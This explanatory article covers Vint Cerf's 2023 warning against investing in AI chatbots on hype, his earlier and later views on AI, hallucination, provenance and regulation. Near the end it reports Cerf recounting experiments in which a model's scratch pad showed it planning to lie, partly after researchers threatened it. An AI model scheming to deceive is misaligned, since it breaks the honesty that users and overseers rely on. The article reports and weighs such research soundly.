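# Vint Cerf's 2023 warning to investors about AI chatbots

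## What did Cerf tell investors in February 2023, and why?

Vinton "Vint" Cerf is an American computer scientist. In 1973, he and Robert Kahn designed TCP/IP, the rules that separate computer networks use to exchange data and so form the internet. They shared the 2004 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Cerf joined Google in October 2005 as a vice president and "chief internet evangelist", a post covering internet policy and the spread of internet access.

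On 13 February 2023, Cerf spoke at TechSurge, a conference that the venture capital firm Celesta Capital held at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. He warned the audience against investing in AI chatbots, or raising money for them, merely because they were fashionable. A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one piece at a time.

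OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, at the end of November 2022, eleven weeks before Cerf spoke. It passed 100 million users faster than any earlier consumer product. Google, whose search engine it seemed to threaten, issued an internal "code red", according to Business Insider's *'Father of the internet' sounds the alarm on the gold rush* (2023). On 6 February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, with a promotional video that contained a mistake. Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. After Reuters pointed this out on 8 February, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8%. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) put the loss in market value at $100 billion. Some Google employees called the launch "rushed" and "botched". Cerf went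 on stage five days after the share price fell.

### The talk at TechSurge

The talk was a conversation with Lareina Yee, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey. In the host's published transcript, Celesta Capital's *Tech Trends Outlook* (2023), Yee asks what Cerf would tell executives considering generative AI, which produces new text, images or other material. Cerf answers that there is "an ethical issue here" and that engineers and entrepreneurs both have a duty to the public to think about what they might be unleashing.

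The television network CNBC reported the remark that made the news, and other outlets copied its report. iPhone in Canada's *Google's 'Chief Internet Evangelist' Warns Against Hasty Investments in AI Chatbots* quotes the remark at length. Cerf told anyone in the room who was thinking "I can sell this to investors because it's a hot topic" not to do it. He also told them to resist a technology that appealed because it was "really cool, even though it doesn't work quite right all the time".

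On a close reading, the first of those sentences is about someone seeking investors' money, a founder or perhaps a fund manager, although most headlines presented Cerf as advising investors. The difference affects what the "ethical issue" was. An investor who loses money on a bad product has been imprudent, but a founder who sells a product on its popularity, knowing that it often fails, is closer to deceiving people. Cerf did not spell out the issue, but this reading fits the rest of what he said better than investment advice does.

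Cerf said that "engineers like me" should find ways to tame the technology so that it did less damage. How much taming a product needed depended on its use. A chatbot that writes a poor short story harms nobody, but bad advice with medical consequences can hurt people, so builders should work on making the worst case less likely. He also said that "most of the problem is people". In CNBC's version, he said that people had not changed in 400 years, let alone 4,000, and that they would pursue their own benefit "and not yours". This worry is separate from the one about mistakes, because a swindler could misuse even a chatbot that never got a fact wrong.

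*'Salad shooter'* (2023), published that evening by the technology news site SiliconANGLE, reports that Cerf said the best application of chatbots for the time being was writing fiction. When someone asked whether there were any better ones, he replied, "Snake oil," and went straight on to the ethical issue. The quip could mean that chatbots are good at writing fraudulent sales pitches, or that the chatbot business is itself such a pitch. The report doesn't make clear which he meant.

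On either reading, Cerf did not oppose AI in general. In the same conversation he praised machine translation, which works well because it depends on strong correlations between texts, and AlphaFold, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. He advised finding tasks that the tools are good at.

Analysts who commented that week doubted that anyone would heed Cerf's warning. In TechNewsWorld's *'Father of Internet' Warns Sinking Money Into Cool AI May Be Uncool*, Greg Sterling of the website Near Media said that most businesses wanted AI for efficiency and savings, that ethics was "a secondary concern or even a non-consideration" for them, and that market pressure would outweigh restraint.

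### How the accounts differ

Celesta Capital posted its transcript on 19 July 2023, five months after the event, and labelled it as edited for brevity and clarity. The transcript covers only part of the conversation. It leaves out the sentence about selling to investors, as well as the snake oil and the salad shooter in SiliconANGLE's headline. These omissions are not evidence that the reporters made anything up. In CNBC's quotation, Cerf says "You were right that we can't always predict" the results, which is a small sign of authenticity because people talk to interviewers that way. Celesta's version has the same thought without "You were right that".

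| Remark | SiliconANGLE, same day | Celesta Capital, edited transcript | CNBC, as iPhone in Canada quotes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling investors a hot topic | absent | absent | present |
| "Snake oil" | present | absent | absent |
| What readers cannot tell from a fact | "an elegantly expressed lie" | "an eloquently expressed lie" | absent |
| Aim of taming the technology | less likely to cause "trouble" | less likely to cause "trouble" | less likely to cause "harm" |
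| What remains a long way off | "the awareness we want" | "real conscious intellect" | "awareness or self-awareness" |

The differences are mostly the kind that arise when people take notes quickly, and only the last row affects the meaning. "Real conscious intellect" refers to having a mind, while "the awareness we want" could mean only that a program can notice when it is wrong. SiliconANGLE and the host place the remark right after the one about telling lies from facts, while iPhone in Canada connects it with chatbots that do not do as they are told. Both contexts concern how well the programs perform, so the more modest reading, that Cerf meant noticing errors, is safer.

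Translation changed the wording further. Asia Business Daily's *'Father of the Internet' Cerf*, which drew on the Korean agency Yonhap, called the biography that Cerf had asked a chatbot to write an "autobiography". It also paraphrased his advice about selling as a direct order, "Do not rush to invest in chatbot AI".

### Why true text can yield false answers

Cerf distrusted chatbots because of how they make sentences. He said at TechSurge that the system had "no clue about what it's doing" and was only generating likely sentences from the words it had produced so far. Drawing on factual material did not help, he said, "because of the way it produces text".

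The process starts with tokens, the units of text that a language model handles, usually words or parts of words. The developer cuts the training text into tokens, and the model learns to estimate, for any run of tokens, how probable each possible next token is. Douglas (2023), in *Large Language Models*, a set of lectures for mathematicians and physicists, describes LLMs in these terms, as models that learn to predict the next word in a text. The chain rule of probability connects the single predictions to a whole text of *n* tokens:

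P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of the entire text. Each factor on the right is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the training texts as probable as possible. To answer a question, the program treats the question as the opening of a text, picks a probable next token, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete.

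The formula gives a sentence a high score when it resembles what people write. It has no term for truth, so a false sentence can score as well as a true one. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

Cerf compared the chatbot to a salad shooter, a kitchen gadget that slices vegetables and drops them into a bowl. "It mixes [facts] together because it doesn't know any better," he said at TechSurge. He expanded on the comparison later in 2023 in *Internet pioneer Vint Cerf*, a Fast Company interview. Just as the gadget chops and tosses carrots, turnips and lettuce, he said, the chatbot chops factual sentences into tokens and assembles the pieces into something that is only "grammatically credible".

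A small example, invented here as an illustration, shows the mechanism. Suppose that the whole training text consists of two sentences, both true by Cerf's own account in McKinsey's *Internet cocreator on how to make the internet more accessible*:

- Kahn supplied the original vision.
- Cerf supplied the sketch.

Suppose also that the model is very crude and uses only the last two words to choose the next. If it starts with "Cerf", the next two words are "supplied" and "the", each with probability 1. In the training text, "supplied the" is followed once by "original" and once by "sketch", so each has probability 1/2. After "original", the next word is "vision" with probability 1. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole sequence is 1 × 1 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. So half the time the model produces "Cerf supplied the original vision", which is false, even though every run of three words in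 it comes from a true sentence.

The crude model fails because its two-word window no longer includes the name. A real LLM uses a much longer stretch of text, so "Cerf" still affects its predictions at the end of the sentence, and this kind of mistake becomes much rarer. It can still happen because a real model has seldom seen the exact same sequence of words in training and has to rely on similar ones. Texts about Cerf and Kahn are very similar because they mention the same protocols and the same prize, often in the same sentence. The blog of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, described a real case in which an LLM credited the blogger with a remark by Feiyue Wang, a Chinese researcher who had spoken at the same 2017 conference in Beijing.

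The salad shooter only loosely describes how an LLM works. An LLM stores weights shaped by its training text, not chopped-up sentences, and tokens are mostly smaller than the "little phrases" Cerf spoke of. But the comparison correctly conveys that the process destroys provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, which Cerf stressed to Fast Company. The finished sentence doesn't show what text it came from, so a reader has nothing to check it against. In a later contribution to Imagining the Digital Future's *Expect significant impact by 2035*, Cerf described the fault more technically, writing that training by "fill in the blanks" does not take full account of the contexts in which tokens appear.

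Cerf's point about sentences rested on a broader one about understanding. He told Urs (2023), in *Is AI the Future of Everything?*, that whatever models of the world these systems seem to have are "dimly reflected in the statistics of text". They have access only to what people have written about the world. His example, which he also used at TechSurge, was a table. A two-year-old soon learns that a box, a chair or a lap can serve as one, and Cerf was not convinced that any AI could generalise that way from so little experience.

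The weakest link in the argument is the inference from how a model was trained to what it can do. We know the program was rewarded for predicting the next word, but not what it had to learn to do that well. Someone guessing the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, for example, does better by following the plot. Douglas treats it as an open question how models trained this way come to perform other tasks that display intelligence. Cerf partly acknowledged this in October 2023, when he told ConnectSafely in *Internet Pioneer Vint Cerf on What They Did Right* (2023) that "we still don't fully understand" how the models do what they do. Next-word prediction therefore explains why fluent falsehoods are possible, and even likely if nothing is done to prevent them. It doesn't show how often they will occur in a given product, which has to be measured.

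Developers were already using human feedback to correct chatbots, but Cerf thought there was too little of it. People rate a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. At TechSurge he said that success was still a long way away, because "the rate of human feedback is very low" compared with the amount of text the systems take in. Feedback is indeed scarce by comparison, since raters read answers one at a time and the training text is more than any person could read. But this imbalance would be decisive only if each rating corrected a single fact. It matters much less if a model can learn a general habit, such as declining to answer when its estimates are uncertain, from a modest number of ratings.

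### The biography, the obituary and the emoji

At TechSurge, Cerf said he had asked ChatGPT for his own biography and it "got a bunch of things wrong". *Computing pioneer criticizes ChatGPT AI tech for making things up*, an unsigned repost of another news report, adds that he was surprised that ChatGPT made up false information from a factual foundation. The repost is poor evidence by itself, but the surprise fits what he said elsewhere.

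In the second test, Cerf gave a publicly available chatbot the prompt "Write a 700-word obituary for Vint Cerf." It returned "a considerable degree of invented but false statements" about his life and work, he wrote in *Large Language Models*, his August 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. He described what seems to be the same experiment to Fast Company, adding that the chatbot credited him with things other people had done and credited other people with things he had done. He appears to have built the salad shooter explanation around this pattern, which the illustration above also shows.

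Cerf knew the right answers better than anyone, so there is little doubt that the errors were real. He is also a public figure about whom a great deal of accurate text exists, and a model that makes mistakes about him will presumably do worse on someone rarely mentioned on the web. The reports establish that the failure happened on an easy subject, to a user who was not trying to trick the machine. But no error rate can be worked out from them, because they don't count the mistakes or indicate that he repeated the prompts.

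The emoji test involved no facts about anyone, only a trivial instruction. Cerf asked a chatbot to put an emoji at the end of a sentence. It left the emoji out and apologised when he complained. His point, as iPhone in Canada reports it, was that what a chatbot says it will do can be very different from what it does. For a buyer who wants software to perform a task, this may be the most troubling of the three results.

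### The conflict of interest

Cerf worked for Google, which had just lost $100 billion in market value trying to catch up with the product he was criticising. SiliconANGLE's report that day noted that he and the other Google figure who spoke at the conference, Alphabet's chairman John Hennessy, could be expected to express doubts about the work of OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The site granted that there "may be something to that", but said that men with their records in computing were hard to dismiss.

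The technology commentator Stephen Arnold criticized Cerf more bluntly in ArnoldIT's *Vint Cerf* (2023), written in May about a later interview in which Cerf again urged caution. Arnold described Google as "doing big time public relations" while others drew the attention. He asked how cautious the young Google had been when it built its advertising business, and he called Cerf "no expert in smart software". In February, TechNewsWorld had remarked that Cerf's pleas appeared to be aimed at slowing the release of AI products.

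Cerf's defenders can point out that he did not single out Google's rival. In CNBC's quotation, "doesn't always work the way we would like it to" refers to "ChatGPT or Google's version of that", and the host's transcript names ChatGPT and Bard together. A vice president doing public relations for Google would be unlikely to remind venture capitalists that week that its new product was unreliable.

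That rebuts the charge that he was running down a competitor, but it is a weaker response to the charge that Google stood to gain from delay. Bard's mistake had already been widely reported, so admitting it did Google little further harm, and general caution about chatbots helps whichever company is behind. His detailed example was also a biography written by ChatGPT, at a time when only selected testers could use Bard.

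Better support for Cerf's warning comes from people who did not share his stake. *'Father of the internet' Vint Cerf tells investors to think* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, said around the same time that programs like ChatGPT could make "horrible mistakes". It also cites Google's head of search, who conceded that chatbots could give "convincing but completely fictitious answers", but he had the same employer as Cerf and so does not provide independent support. Cerf had also expressed doubts about AI years before ChatGPT existed. Anyone with a ChatGPT account in February 2023 could test his central claim by asking for a biography of someone they knew well and counting the mistakes.

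## What had Cerf said about AI before 2023?

Cerf had been making sceptical remarks about AI since at least April 2016, nearly seven years before TechSurge. At an event at the Italian embassy in Washington that month, someone asked him about the risk of robots overthrowing humans. Nextgov's *Buggy Software Is Scarier Than A Robot Takeover* (2016) reports that he did not fear this, because AI was not sophisticated enough. He worried more about ordinary software in devices that run unsupervised, and said he avoided the massage chairs at Google's office because he was sure one would fold up with him in it.

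Cerf argued that a machine can do harm without being intelligent if its program contains a mistake and it has enough autonomy for the mistake to take effect before anyone steps in. He added that people were careless about updating the software in their heating systems and other equipment, and that the headline he feared was "100,000 Refrigerators Attack Bank of America". Six months later attackers came close to this when they used millions of infected devices to flood Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's directory service. Cerf had judged that danger well, but it came from poor security, so his foresight is little evidence of how well he judged AI.

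Cerf was mostly cheerful about AI when he lectured at Elon University in North Carolina on 30 September 2016. According to Elon University's *We're only in the "early days" of artificial intelligence* (2016), he showed videos of self-driving cars and walking robots and expected such machines to do "a lot of good" in the long run. He found it "a little unnerving to think we're building machines we don't understand", but said that nobody understood the internet any longer either. He also complained that AI had a long way to go before it could see everything on the web, much of which search engines could not read. By 2023 he was arguing that even accurate information did not stop AI from producing false statements.

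In February 2017, Cerf and a colleague asked who is accountable when an autonomous system fails or someone hacks it. They argued that policymakers should not restrict connected devices too early, but should act before protections became hard to build in. In June he told Captain (2017), in *The Internet's Future Is More Fragile Than Ever*, that he expected accidents and court cases to change how people viewed responsibility for software. He wanted programmers to feel that responsibility before the accidents happened, much as he would later ask "engineers like me" to tame chatbots. His July column, *A Brittle and Fragile Future* (2017), was about malware and the ethics of designing connected devices, not neural networks.

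### "Artificial idiot" and "artificial idiocy"

Cerf made his best-known joke about AI in Washington on 9 May 2017 (the date is from Route Fifty's *Keeping the IoT safe*, 2017), at a summit on connected devices hosted by the local chapter of the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association. "AI stands for artificial idiot," he told a largely federal audience, according to Nextgov's *Father of the Internet* (2017). He called a Microsoft chatbot, evidently Tay, "a good example of how an AI system can learn the wrong ways". Microsoft had put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrawn it within a day because users had taught it to post abuse.

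Tay drew on what people wrote to it, so anyone could corrupt it by talking to it. Its faults came from that input, and a developer could reduce them by filtering it. Tay is therefore a poor precedent for the 2023 warning, which was about errors that arise even when the input is true.

He used the joke again on 5 April 2019, in a talk at Purdue University in Indiana called "What IF Machines Thought Like Humans?". Boston Global Forum's *Vint Cerf talks about Human Thinking vs. Machine Thinking* (2019) quotes him as saying he had always thought AI "might be best described as 'Artificial Idiocy'". This time he was talking about the difference between machine learning and general intelligence, rather than about gullibility. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples. He defined general intelligence as the ability to form a model of a concept from a lot of input and then reason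 about the model, and he thought most AI projects lacked it.

### The glass and the table

Cerf had made the same point to Captain in 2017, using a glass of water as an example. A person's model of the glass, he said, is "a container that contains liquid", and because that model isn't specific to one glass, the person can handle others too. He said very few AI programs could abstract models from the world like this. Even playing the board game Go brilliantly, as DeepMind's software had recently done, was not the same as planning a vacation or working out one's taxes.

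At Purdue, Cerf used a table as his example instead of a glass. Strictly speaking, he said, a table is a flat surface perpendicular to the gravitational field, but people think of it as something to put things on, so they can see that other objects would serve. This is the reasoning behind his 2023 remark about the two-year-old who accepts a box or a lap as a table.

Suppose the child has seen plates and cups on two or three tables. To recognise that the box can also serve as a table, the child has to ignore the legs, the colour and the wood, and keep only the fact that things stay where someone puts them. The child then looks for that property in the box. The lap is harder because it looks nothing like a table and disappears when the person stands up. A program trained on labelled photographs may have learned only what tables look like, in which case it has no basis for classifying a lap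 as one.

The example combines the claim that machines do not form abstract concepts with the claim that they need far more examples than a child does. The second could be true even if the first is false, since a program might need a million examples and still learn the right concept. The comparison also understates the child's experience, because a two-year-old has seen few tables but has spent thousands of hours watching and handling objects of all kinds. Still, Cerf's wording at Purdue was modest. He said that this way of thinking was "missing in most artificial intelligence projects", which describes the field in 2019 and leaves open what machines could ever do.

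### Changed pixels and cooler data centres

From 2018, Cerf usually criticized AI as "brittle". He meant that a system that performs superbly on familiar cases can fail badly on a slightly different one, and that its makers often cannot predict which one. He was referring to neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple calculations governed by adjustable weights. In his 2018 column *On Neural Networks*, Cerf described himself as "only a layman" in the subject. He had therefore already conceded his lack of expertise when Stephen Arnold gibed in 2023 that he was no expert in smart software.

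The column describes brittleness geometrically. Each pixel's brightness is a separate dimension, so an image is one point in a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixels. Hyperplanes, the many-dimensional counterparts of a line across a sheet of paper, separate images of dogs from images of cats. Changing some pixels moves the point slightly, which may be enough to carry it across the boundary.

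Some invented numbers show how slight the change can be. Let a simple classifier compute a score for a greyscale image of *n* pixels:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the classifier gives to that pixel. A positive score means "dog" and a negative one "cat". For example, a picture of a dog might have 150,000 pixels, each with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and score 5. If we darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Together, the changes lower it by 15, to −10, so the classifier reports a cat. No pixel has changed by more than 1% of the full range, and a person would see the same dog.

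Cerf wrote about changing a small number of pixels, which is harder. In this example one pixel can lower the score by at most 0.01, so more than 500 would have to change drastically. Real networks have uneven weights and curved boundaries, so fewer pixels can be enough. Either way, someone usually has to search for the right changes, because random noise raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, and the effects mostly cancel. Errors caused by changed pixels are good evidence that a network does not recognize images the way people do, but weak evidence about how often it will fail an ordinary user.

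Cerf also confused two techniques. He attributed the altered dog image to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make convincing fake images by training against a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. Altering an image to fool a classifier is a different method, and the result is called an adversarial example. The mistake doesn't affect his point about brittleness.

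Cerf's fullest statement on AI in this period was his 2019 column *AI Is Not an Excuse!* He wrote "Sorry, wrong answer" in reply to people who put off difficult problems because they expected AI to solve them eventually. He still gave machine learning a good deal of credit for speech recognition, translation and systems that help to identify patients at risk. He also credited it with saving 40% of the power at Google's data centres, where a trained system controlled the cooling. The 2018 column makes clear that this meant 40% of the power used for cooling.

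He then wrote about failures, saying we can predict that a system will fail somewhere but perhaps not how, just as an insurer may know that 1% of men over 85 will die next year without knowing which ones. (The real death rate is many times higher.) The comparison makes machine learning seem more predictable than it is. An insurer can set a price because the death rate hardly changes from year to year, whereas a network's error rate in one setting may not predict its error rate in another.

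Cerf concluded in the column that AI's promise does not excuse programmers from "crafting high-quality, reliable software that is resistant to abuse". His examples were finding bugs and delivering updates safely. A device must be able to check who sent an update and whether anyone altered it in transit, which requires careful design but not AI. This argument does not depend on his low opinion of neural networks, because even if AI were certain to solve such problems in ten years, people would be relying on faulty software until then.

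The same year, Cerf agreed to speak at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee on "Risk factors in the Overhyping of AI and Machine Learning". *Vint Cerf on AI, at ORNL* (Sill, 2019), a mailing-list exchange from shortly before the talk, quotes his abstract, which describes machine learning as "narrow and brittle" and, along with blockchain, as part of "an overhyped mantra". Another member of the list, Stuart LaForge, replied that small biological brains are brittle too, as a housefly at a window shows, and that humans also fail dramatically. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a brittle system cannot be intelligent, but it doesn't address Cerf's practical point that people should fit their expectations to a system's weaknesses.

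### Good intentions, a sonnet and the watchers

Cerf repeatedly raised the responsibility of engineers in these years. At Purdue, he said programmers should be "thoughtful and careful about the software we write and release into the wild", according to Purdue Engineering's *Google's Cerf*. At the Institute for the Future (IFTF), he spoke of an "enormous responsibility" on people who build machine-learning tools without knowing whether the training is adequate.

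In the summer of 2020, Cerf expected "a good-faith effort" to make AI ethical but was sceptical that it would bring the desired outcomes, according to IAPP's *Study looks at advances, long-term impact of AI*. He explained that "our ability to predict various kinds of failures and their consequences is limited", the technology news site VentureBeat reported. He was responding to a canvass that asked 602 technologists, researchers and others whether most AI systems would follow ethical principles focused on the public good by 2030, and 68% said no. Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021), which warns that the sample was not random, found that the main worry was the pursuit of profit and social control. Cerf came closer to that view later, at TechSurge, where he blamed people's self-interest.

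Cerf came closest to his 2023 argument in a keynote at the supercomputing conference SC21 on 16 November 2021. SC21's *Computing and the Humanities* (2021) billed it as a talk on what computing could do for the study of literature and art. Cerf opened with a system trained on Shakespeare's works that, given the beginning of Sonnet 73, produced the rest with one word wrong. BigDATAwire's *Internet Pioneer Vint Cerf on Shakespeare, Chatbots, and Being Human at SC21* (2021) reports that he insisted the system had generated the poem from statistics rather than looking it up. Given an opening that Shakespeare never wrote, it would still produce "a statistically valid conclusion". A skilled forger could therefore write a few convincing lines, let the machine finish, claim to have discovered a lost sonnet and sell it as an NFT, a digital certificate of ownership, for $69 million.

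The sonnet was presumably among the works the system had trained on. The same procedure therefore gives near-perfect recall in the first case and pure invention in the second, and a reader can't tell from the text which one it is. Cerf would say most of this about ChatGPT fifteen months later. But the 2021 story has no honest user. Its forger uses the machine to deceive, whereas nobody wanted the errors in Cerf's 2023 biography.

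In the second half of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Cerf's column *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* ("Who will watch the watchers?") listed "conversational chatbots" among the applications emerging from machine learning but said no more about them. The harms he described came from self-driving cars, cancer diagnosis, weapons that hit friendly forces, and decisions on loans and parole, where a network trained on past human decisions can absorb their bias. He wondered whether developers could train independent "watcher networks" to signal that another network had probably made a mistake. Colleagues told him that researchers were already working on ways for a model to estimate its own uncertainty. The watchers would need to be independent because one trained on the same biased decisions would miss the same mistakes. They would also need a supply of corrections. Cerf imagined them learning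 from human or artificial observers, and at TechSurge he complained that chatbots received too little human feedback.

### What was new in February 2023

Cerf had made three parts of the warning before 2023. He had been asking programmers to take responsibility since 2017, calling neural networks brittle since 2018 and criticizing hype since 2019. The claim that a chatbot will answer a sincere question with fluent falsehoods was new, although he had come close to it with the sonnet. The advice about investors was also new. His earlier audiences were mostly engineers, students and officials, and he had come closest to discussing what people might sell in his joke about the forged Shakespeare.

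Cerf's earlier statements bear on the suspicion that he was speaking for Google in 2023. He called machine learning brittle and overhyped when Google was among its leaders, and in columns that drew most of their success stories from Google and DeepMind, so those doubts cannot have been a response to ChatGPT. The earlier statements are weaker evidence against the suspicion for the two new parts of his warning, the claim about falsehoods and the advice about selling a hot topic, because he voiced these only after a competitor's chatbot had put Google under pressure. Both also have innocent explanations. ChatGPT had given him and everyone else something to test for falsehoods, and he gave the advice about selling to a room full of venture capitalists.

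## What has Cerf said about AI since the warning?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and Cerf's colleague at Google, gave a much graver warning within three months of Cerf's talk at TechSurge. He left Google at the start of May 2023, saying that machines would become more intelligent than humans and that he wanted to speak freely about the danger. Cerf talked to him about it. Times Higher Education's *Academia must respond to AI advances, says Google's Cerf* (2023) reports that Cerf understood Hinton's concerns but thought Hinton could have said everything publicly as a Google executive. Cerf was also a Google executive, so he was defending his own freedom to speak as well. He stressed the danger that people would abuse AI, deliberately or by accident, and wanted universities to teach them to use it safely.

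### How close is superintelligence?

The singularity is a supposed point at which AI exceeds human intelligence and change becomes uncontrollable. Ray Kurzweil, a Google director of engineering, had long predicted it. Cerf told Urs in May 2023 that he disagreed with Kurzweil's view that it was near. By Cerf's account, Kurzweil often pointed out that the number of computers on the internet was approaching the number of neurons in a brain. Cerf replied that the connections between neurons matter more than their number, and that he had yet to see anything comparable in machines. This is a good reply to the neuron comparison but a weaker one to Kurzweil's broader case, which rests on the growth of computing power. Cerf granted that Kurzweil had predicted that growth well.

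He did see something close to superintelligence in AlphaFold, though only in one narrow field. The program had predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins, which people could never have done unaided. Cerf said, and repeated in 2025, that these were all the proteins human DNA might produce, but the figure covers proteins from all forms of life.

When Urs raised existential risk, Cerf pointed to provenance, stronger authentication, accountability and liability, backed by legislation. Liability deters companies that expect to be around to pay, so it is a reasonable answer to bad medical advice but not to human extinction, which would leave no courts to enforce it. It might still help if smaller accidents came first and paying for them made companies more careful, but Cerf gave no reason to expect that order.

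By January 2024 Cerf sounded less sure. He told the journalist John Battelle, in *Maybe We Need an Internet Driver's License* (2024), that Kurzweil made "a very, very potent argument", though he still thought the singularity was further off. He had been struck by a chatbot's response when a Google colleague asked it to reverse a random string of characters. The chatbot did so, then added a working Python program for the task, which nobody had requested. In his introduction, Battelle overstates what Cerf said by writing that he raised the possibility that the singularity is closer than we might think. In the same answer, Cerf warned that passing the bar exam does not make a bot a lawyer, and called for better tests of what these systems can do.

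### "I don't buy that argument anymore"

The clearest change came in 2026. In *Internet Creator Vint Cerf on AI, AGI & What Comes Next*, released on 26 April, the podcast host William Leonard Pickard asked Cerf whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work, already existed. Cerf said yes, "in some domains". This was a smaller change than it sounds, because AGI by that definition is not confined to some domains, his main example was recall, and he had said much the same about AlphaFold three years earlier.

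Cerf has since changed his view on whether LLMs merely repeat patterns of words without understanding them. Critics who think so sometimes call the models "stochastic parrots", and Cerf made a similar point in 2023 when he compared them to a salad shooter. He later told Pickard, "I don't buy that argument anymore," and said he had no doubt that AI could produce ideas and insights.

He had changed his mind after learning about embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a token, and Cerf asked his listeners to imagine a list of 2,000. Two are enough to show the idea. Suppose that a model represents "cat" as (0.9, 0.1), "dog" as (0.8, 0.2) and "invoice" as (0.1, 0.9). Engineers often measure how close two such lists are by the cosine of the angle between them:

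cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the arrow from the origin to the point a. The formula gives 0.99 for cat and dog, and 0.22 for cat and invoice. Training adjusts the points' coordinates along with the rest of the model, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to end up close together because that helps with prediction. So a program that learns only to predict the next token can still develop a kind of map of meanings.

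Cerf said he had not appreciated this until he began spending his weekends using Gemini, Google's chatbot, to learn how AI works. Three years earlier, in 2023, he had told Urs that chatbots were fine for entertainment but not for giving advice.

LLMs already used embeddings in February 2023, so Cerf's knowledge had changed rather than the basic technique. Embeddings also don't remove the fault he had complained about. Good embeddings should place Cerf and Kahn close together, which is one reason a model might confuse them. Cerf still said that the models hallucinate. His further claim that thinking is semantics, and that these systems deal directly in it, is weaker, because a thesaurus also groups words by meaning without thinking.

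At TechSurge Cerf had said that most of the problem was people, but he later came to worry about the models themselves too. In 2026 he described a New Yorker article about experiments in which researchers read a model's "scratch pad", the working text it produces before it answers, and saw it "plotting and planning to lie". He found this "very eerie reading". Cerf was passing on what he had read, and in some of the experiments the researchers had first threatened the model, so his account doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Planning to lie is still a different kind of failure from a muddled biography, which involves no plan to deceive.

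He brought up the article while answering a question from Pickard about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. "I think we're still groping our way forward," Cerf said. He stressed that he was no expert and that people at Google DeepMind understood far more than he did. It seemed to him that nobody fully knew why the models succeed or fail, and that making them safe would require understanding this.

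Cerf had also grown more hopeful about what AI could do for science. He expected it to solve problems that people had failed to solve, but he was unsure that medicine would be able to treat every illness within 10 to 20 years, a forecast Pickard attributed to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Cerf said that models work from what people have already discovered, and that new science often has to wait for an instrument that can measure something new. His example was LIGO, the detector that confirmed Einstein's century-old prediction of gravitational waves.

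### Provenance and unwarranted trust

Cerf's first remedy for false answers was provenance. He told Fast Company in spring 2023 that someone needed to work out how to connect a chatbot's output with its input, and admitted that he had no technical answer. He told Urs it was like the art world, where a painting's history helps a buyer judge whether it is genuine. By 2024 he was saying that, as a user, he should be able to ask a chatbot which information it had used, which websites that came from, and whether sources he trusted agreed.

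A model that answers only from its weights can't reliably supply this, but developers can have the program search for documents first and write its answer from them. The reader then gets links, but still has to open them to check whether they support the answer. Cerf saw that many people would not bother, "because it takes work", so he proposed an "internet driver's license". He meant training in the hazards, like a learner driver's, not a test that people must pass before going online.

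In April 2025, Cerf made the broader point that those introducing AI should involve sociologists, psychologists and anthropologists, which he said the builders of the internet "didn't really do" (Constellation Research, *Vint Cerf on AI, critical thinking, the internet's future*, 2025).

His fullest discussion of trust is a January 2025 essay about life with AI in 2035. Cerf (2025) predicted that the models' ease of use and "superficial appearance of rationality" would "almost certainly lead to unwarranted trust". Developers had ways to reduce errors, such as training on human feedback and linking a model to specialised tools, but none was fully reliable. Even if things improved a good deal by 2035, he wrote, greater dependence would make one failure more likely to set off others.

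A more accurate chatbot could cause more harm if its users stop checking its answers. Suppose a chatbot makes 10 mistakes in 100 answers, and a wary user checks them all and catches 9, missing one. If a later version makes only 2 mistakes in 100, but the user has come to trust it and checks nothing, both get through. These figures are invented, and a large enough improvement would outweigh the loss of vigilance, but a product's error rate alone is not enough to work out how much harm it does. Cerf expected people to be careless because they "value convenience over risk", and he thought regulation would follow accidents, as it had with cars.

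### Rules for uses

Cerf wanted governments to regulate what people do with LLMs and leave the models alone. He argued in July 2023, on The Economist's *Vint Cerf on how to wisely regulate AI*, that rules for specific applications would avoid stifling innovation. Six months later, he told Battelle that regulating the technology itself was "premature" because nobody understood the models well enough to write rules for how they should work. He said regulators could still rank uses by risk, much as he had done at TechSurge, with fiction near the bottom and medicine and financial advice near the top. He thought anyone selling high-risk applications should have to show evidence of safety, and he replied "Exactly" when Battelle suggested that such a company might also accept some liability.

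He made this case partly by contrast with the European Union, which in his view regulates because something bad might happen, while America waits until something bad has happened. But the EU's AI Act, on which negotiators had reached a deal the month before, also sorts many uses by risk. Unlike his proposal, it also places duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

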